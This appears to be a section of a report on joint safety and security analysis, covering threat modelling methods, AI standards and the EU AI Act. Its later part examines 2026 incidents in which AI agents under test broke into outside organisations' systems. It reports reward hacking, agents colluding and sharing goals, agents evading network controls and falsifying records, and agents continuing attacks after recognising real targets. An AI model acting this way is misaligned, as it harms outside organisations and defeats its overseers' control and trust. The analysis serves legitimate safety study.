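The tree above does not show this conflict, because its top event is a failure to brake. Needless braking requires a second tree, in which the lamp appears as a new attack that costs perhaps €50. A team that draws only the first tree will record the rule as a pure improvement. More elaborate methods may not help much. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 of them and found that none had introduced a new way to represent how safety and security interact or to measure the trade-off between them.

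People therefore have to look for conflicts themselves. Chockalingam and colleagues describe a method called CHASSIS, which ends with a discussion of conflicts between the safety and security measures. For the doubtful picture, the discussion might lead to a compromise where the car warns the driver and slows down gradually. This gives the lorry driver time to react but protects the pedestrian less than a full stop would. Adding a radar would reduce the drawbacks of this compromise, because a lamp does not blind radar.

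### Evidence from a model boat

Researchers could test whether a joint analysis finds more problems than two separate ones by giving the same system to several similar teams, having half do a joint analysis and half do separate ones, and counting the problems each team finds. The comparisons described here are less rigorous.

In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) studied Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. They had already analysed it with STPA followed by STPA-Sec. They then added five threat-modelling methods, one at a time, to see whether each revealed anything new.

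| Method added to STPA-Sec | New threats or vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases, which describe what a malicious user might do | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| A model of the social relationships around the system | 0 |

The threats from the data flow diagram mostly concerned missing encryption. The researchers had included loss of information among the unacceptable losses from the start, but they explain that the control loops in STPA draw attention to how the boat steers, so an analyst can easily overlook data that plays no part in steering. A carmaker that uses STPA-Sec would probably also benefit from a data flow diagram, which it can derive from the control diagram with little extra work.

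Torkildson and colleagues also reversed the order, doing the security analysis before the safety analysis. They identified four more kinds of communication that needed encryption, such as messages between the remote control and the boat's computer. Interference with any of them could lead to an unsafe command. They conclude that starting with security reveals more safety risks, and recommend doing a security analysis both before and after STPA.

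The order of the analyses may not explain the difference. The same researchers were analysing the same boat a second time, so they knew it better. They also used a more detailed diagram, which included elements such as the 4G connection, and they do not report how many unsafe commands they found with each order. The result supports using a more detailed diagram more strongly than it supports doing the security analysis first.

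*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) mentions an earlier comparison of FMVEA and CHASSIS on a system for cars. Both are joint methods, so the comparison could not show whether joint analysis is better than separate analysis. For now, the case for combining the two analyses depends more on examples such as the doubtful picture, where either team alone could approve a safeguard that the other would reject.

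### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. This includes a network failing to detect a man in a dark coat at dusk. Its list of causes does not mention attackers, so a carmaker that follows it still needs ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks such as a raincoat patterned to fool the network.

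ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) applies to industry in general and covers three ways AI and safety functions can be related. AI can be part of a safety function, as in the pedestrian detector. A conventional safety function can keep AI-controlled equipment safe, as when a simple program limits how hard the car may brake. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements.

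Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. ISO/IEC registered the first part, *Requirements*, as a project in May 2024. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the series covers general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That would give safety engineers a reason to ask for the threat list, though "general considerations" suggests they will have to look elsewhere for a method.

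### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires something close to both analyses for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that its intended use can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse. This process resembles hazard analysis, except that the losses include violations of rights.

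Article 15 is closer to threat identification. It requires a system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The attacks listed include data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, model evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not listed, although the wording on inputs designed to make a model fail probably covers it. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than an annotator who has permission to edit the training data, so a provider should not use that phrase as the only test for what belongs on the threat list.

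The Act does not prescribe a joint method, but Article 15 requires security measures to be appropriate to the risks. A provider can hardly judge whether they are without the results of the analysis under Article 9. For example, if a poisoned recruitment model would reject qualified applicants from one ethnic group, the harm to their rights should affect how carefully the provider protects the training data.

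The carmaker does not have to follow these two articles directly for its braking function, because the Act deals separately with vehicles under EU type approval, the system for authorising new models. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. If the same carmaker used AI to screen job applicants, both articles would apply to that system.

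Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 partly because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had not finished the supporting standards. The Commission had asked for separate standards on risk management and cybersecurity, so providers may have to connect the two analyses themselves. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following TR 5469 or ISO/PAS 8800 does not create that presumption.

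## When the AI system is itself the source of the threat

Unlike a pedestrian detector, which an attacker can copy, alter or fool, an AI agent that operates a computer can itself break into other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Whether an analyst should list such a break-in as a threat or a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

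### One agent, several boundaries

When a car's braking function activates for no reason in front of a lorry, the carmaker's safety team sees a hazard, because its own system endangers people outside it. The haulage company that owns the lorry sees something outside its own system that could damage that system. Under the broad ISO/IEC definition, which does not require intent, the car is a source of threats to the haulage company.

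Hugging Face, a company that developers use to share AI models and datasets, was in the position of the haulage company. Its system was its own servers, and OpenAI's agents were an external threat source. The flaws in the servers were vulnerabilities, the break-in was the incident, and the loss of private data was part of the harm.

OpenAI's system includes the agents, the computers it tests them on and the staff who supervise the tests. The hazard was that an agent under test could act on computers outside the test. This hazard existed before the agents had reached anyone, just as a car that doesn't brake for people pushing bicycles is a hazard even on an empty road.

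OpenAI could also draw a smaller boundary around its research computers, leaving the agents outside. The agents attacked those computers too, so a security team could list the agents as a threat source while a safety team lists the hazard. The security team would strengthen the computers, but the safety team could also change or cancel the tests.

OpenAI had apparently recognised the hazard in some form, since its technical report of August 2026 says that its network controls were meant to address unauthorised outbound activity. But the company was slow to notice that the controls no longer worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. One team saw disallowed internet access in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that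 the leaders who dealt with a related incident on 5 July did not know that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

### What the agents damaged, and why

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during tests of their hacking ability. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face bore most of the harm. The agents also used a customer's account at another service and took over a computer that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal. At OpenAI, they caused an outage and later gained administrator control of a group of research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

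OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also acknowledges that the tests ran without the safeguards and monitoring it uses elsewhere.

The impossible tasks resemble what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, because they turned a weakness in the agents, their tendency to keep trying, into dangerous behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

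METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a contractor from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were searching for solutions to the tasks, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better test score.

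METR's inquiry was independent but narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI models to read most of the records, and agreed not to examine the safeguards. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of them led to break-ins at three organisations. The first organisation lost credentials, and a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. The second, a security company, lost credentials after it automatically ran harmful software that a model had published, which ran on 15 systems in all. The third had an internet-facing application compromised. The two organisations Anthropic had reached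 by the time of the report had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But the models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the company supplying the tests, and they treated the real computers they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to make a model act as its developer intends.

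The behaviour of the three models only partly supports this. The newest stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. The oldest recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and continued each time.

This account is Anthropic's own. METR agreed to talks about a review. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic covers the company's internal research and is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's explanation of the causes.

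### Adversarial, accidental or neither

Of NIST's four kinds of threat source, OpenAI's agents seem closest to the adversarial kind, because they looked for a way in, shared what they found and divided up the work. But NIST's adversaries are people or states, and nothing in the reports suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

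The accidental category fits the Anthropic case better, because somebody left internet access open by mistake. But the open connection alone would have harmed no one, and a model still had to choose a target and break in. "Accidental" hardly describes the agents in the OpenAI case, which, according to METR, realised that their actions were outside their task and unethical.

The structural category, which covers failed equipment and software, may also apply. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Anthropic case to a malfunction caused by the misconfigured tests, though it is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the organisation's official view. "Malfunction" describes the test environment better than the models, which did what the tests required, but to the wrong computers. The environmental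 category fits neither case.

The single label that fits best is "adversarial" for OpenAI's agents and "accidental" for the Anthropic case, but both labels leave out something important. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) combines the two ideas in its title. "Accidental attack" is accurate if "accidental" refers to the company and "attack" to what the agents did.

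A team can avoid the problem by making two entries. For Anthropic, the first would be "staff leave a test connected to the internet", which has an accidental source, and the second would be "an agent under test breaks into a computer it can reach". NIST's ratings for adversaries are partly usable for the second entry. A team can test the agent's capability, but nobody can rate its intent with confidence. Targeting varied a lot between incidents. OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face because it might hold material about their tests, while the model that harmed the security company did not know the company existed.

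### The other meaning of "threat model"

Companies that build the most capable AI models also use "threat model" for a path from something a model can do to severe harm. For example:

model finds unknown software flaws → criminal uses one against a hospital → hospital loses its records → patients are harmed

The developer tests whether the model can do the first step and decides what safeguards it needs. Google DeepMind took this approach in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where it looks for the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to such harm.

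A security engineer's threat model starts with a system to protect and may list dozens of threats to it. The developer's version usually describes one route by which the system could harm the public. It is closer to hazard analysis in that harm goes from the system to its surroundings. Both meanings can appear in the same company's documents. OpenAI's technical report uses the older, security meaning when it advises other organisations to include coordinated AI agents in their threat models.

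Analysts sometimes estimate risk by giving each step on the path to harm a probability and combining the probabilities. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) say this can work for criminals who use AI for hacking, since catalogues of known attacks already break the path into steps. They argue that it fails for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. There is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophe has happened from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

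### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025) divides the risks of very capable AI into four areas. The table illustrates them with the carmaker's agent that handles drivers' complaints.

| Area | What happens | Example | Closest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | An employee uses the agent to find a driver's address | Threat identification |
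| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The agent closes reports it has identified as genuine, because its score depends on closing them | Both |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The agent misreads a complaint and closes a report of a real fault | Hazard analysis |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems together, with no single one at fault | Competing carmakers all cut human checks to save money | Hazard analysis |

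The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Misuse has a human attacker, so the usual questions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and access apply. Mistakes resemble the failures covered by ISO 21448. STPA suits structural risks because it does not depend on a part failing, but the system boundary would have to extend beyond one carmaker.

Misalignment falls between threat identification and hazard analysis. The harm originates in the developer's own system, as in hazard analysis, but some of the remedies come from security. DeepMind proposes treating a model somewhat like an employee the company does not fully trust, with restricted access and monitoring.

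The word "knowingly" separates misalignment from mistakes, and it causes the same difficulty as intent. Two of Anthropic's six runs look like mistakes, because the models acted on false information about where they were. In the other four, a model recognised a real target and continued, which is closer to misalignment. But in two of those, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, and an analyst would have to decide how much that belief excuses. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is easier to classify as misalignment, because many of them wrote in their reasoning that the activity was outside their task.

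### Loss of control as a hazard

Two studies that share an author apply systems-based hazard analysis to loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is the earlier one. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, treats every accident as a loss of control, because some part of the system failed to keep the whole within safe limits. Under this definition, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is an example of loss of control, but AI researchers usually reserve the phrase for a system that people can no longer direct or shut down.

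Barrett and colleagues describe two ways to classify loss of control. Some researchers consider it a harm in itself. More commonly, researchers treat it as a hazardous state, in which people's well-being depends on a system that nobody controls any more. A company that loses control of an agent and regains it an hour later has already suffered a loss under the first view, but has only narrowly avoided one under the second.

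They contribute a set of prompts for finding causes specific to AI. An analyst goes through each part of a control loop, including the controller, its picture of the situation, the sensors and the delays, and considers how an AI system could make that part inadequate. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple loop and do not fully address systems with several AI agents, so an analyst who used them on OpenAI's tests might have missed the most unusual part of the July break-in.

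Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They drew the boundary around the whole company and defined six losses and eight hazards. One of the losses is the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or code, so here loss of control appears as a harm. Two of the hazards are:

- The safeguards do not match what the model can actually do, or how independently it works.
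- The system under evaluation influences the criteria for evaluating it.

In an analysis of a single car, the first of these would only be a cause, like a detector that cannot recognise people pushing bicycles. Here it can count as a hazard because the system being analysed is the company, which includes both its safeguards and its models.

Using STPA, the researchers examined the command to stop an agent. In one unsafe case, the safety team gives the command after the agent has done damage. This can happen without any component failing, either because the warning reaches the team late or because company procedure delays the decision after the warning arrives.

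The July break-in followed a similar course a few weeks later, but the agents were being tested rather than in everyday use. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after the agents' last activity at Hugging Face. The company says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

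Carlucci and colleagues also used two less familiar methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA checks whether a plan for a system assigns every responsibility to somebody. In the published safety frameworks, they found a named role with authority to expand the use of a model but none with authority to reduce it. FRAM looks for ways normal variation in people's work can combine to cause a failure. For example, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code may check whether the code matches the explanation, instead of judging the code independently. As the agent writes more of the code and its tests, reviewers increasingly judge the agent's work by a standard shaped by that work.

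Testing the model alone would not produce any of these findings, because they concern the company around it. The evidence that the findings describe real companies is weaker, because the researchers worked from public documents, and a role that looks vacant may simply be unpublished. They also did not rank the hazards, and they used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios. A developer can best use the results as a list of things to check against its own records.

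FRAM is also limited by its assumption that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues note that an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate this assumption. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the ag
records it examined, although only in small tests. A hazard analysis that treats such records as reliable feedback could reach wrong conclusions.

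### Whether to model the system as an adversary

Some researchers object that calling an AI system an adversary gives it motives nobody has shown it to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, and criticise both for relying too much on anecdotes and attributing human traits too readily. The same criticism would apply to a threat model that includes "the agent wants to escape" because of a few striking transcripts.

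The reports on the two cases partly support the objection. Anthropic found no sign that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own. METR found agents that aimed to falsify their records, but in the cases it saw, they reasoned only about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Copies of the same model also behaved differently. Most agents that found the shared messages joined in, but some refused and described the attack as unethical, so a single rating for the model's intent would describe neither group well.

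Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues defend the other approach in *AI Control* (2023), which is to ask whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to defeat them. In their experiments, GPT-4 played a model that tries to hide backdoors in the code it writes, and they measured how well a weaker but trusted model and a limited amount of human checking could prevent this. They did not claim that GPT-4 wanted to do this, and testing safeguards against an attack does not imply that one is expected.

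The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the worst case can be defined without mentioning motives:

expected harm = average of H(b) over the behaviours b that the agent is likely to show

worst-case harm = the largest H(b) for any behaviour b in B

H(b) is the harm that results from behaviour b with the safeguards in place, and B is the set of everything the agent can do with the access it has. The objection about motives applies only to the first line, which requires estimating which behaviours are likely. But the second line, like the detector's worst-case error, means little unless we can specify what B contains.

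A worst-case analysis also undervalues some useful measures. It gives no weight to instructions to the model, because an adversary would ignore them. OpenAI found afterwards that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits.

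Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer runs 20,000 agents and one in a hundred would leave the test environment. If better instructions cut this rate a hundredfold, the number would fall from 200 agents to two. That would greatly reduce the expected harm, but two may still be too many if they can tell the others how they got out. The developer therefore needs both the instructions and a barrier that does not depend on them.

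The agents also adapted to safeguards as an attacker would, unlike a hazard such as low sun. OpenAI blocked one route on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July its agents had found another. The developer therefore has good reason to test its barriers as it would against a human attacker, even if the agents were only pursuing a higher score. Unlike with most human attackers, it can also remove the reason for the attack by taking the impossible tasks out of the test or rewarding agents that report them.

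The word "adversary" can also obscure who is responsible. Hugging Face could reasonably record the agents as attackers, since it had no say in how OpenAI tested them. If OpenAI recorded only that "agents attacked Hugging Face", it would leave out its own decisions to run the tests without the usual monitoring and to let them continue after the alert in June.
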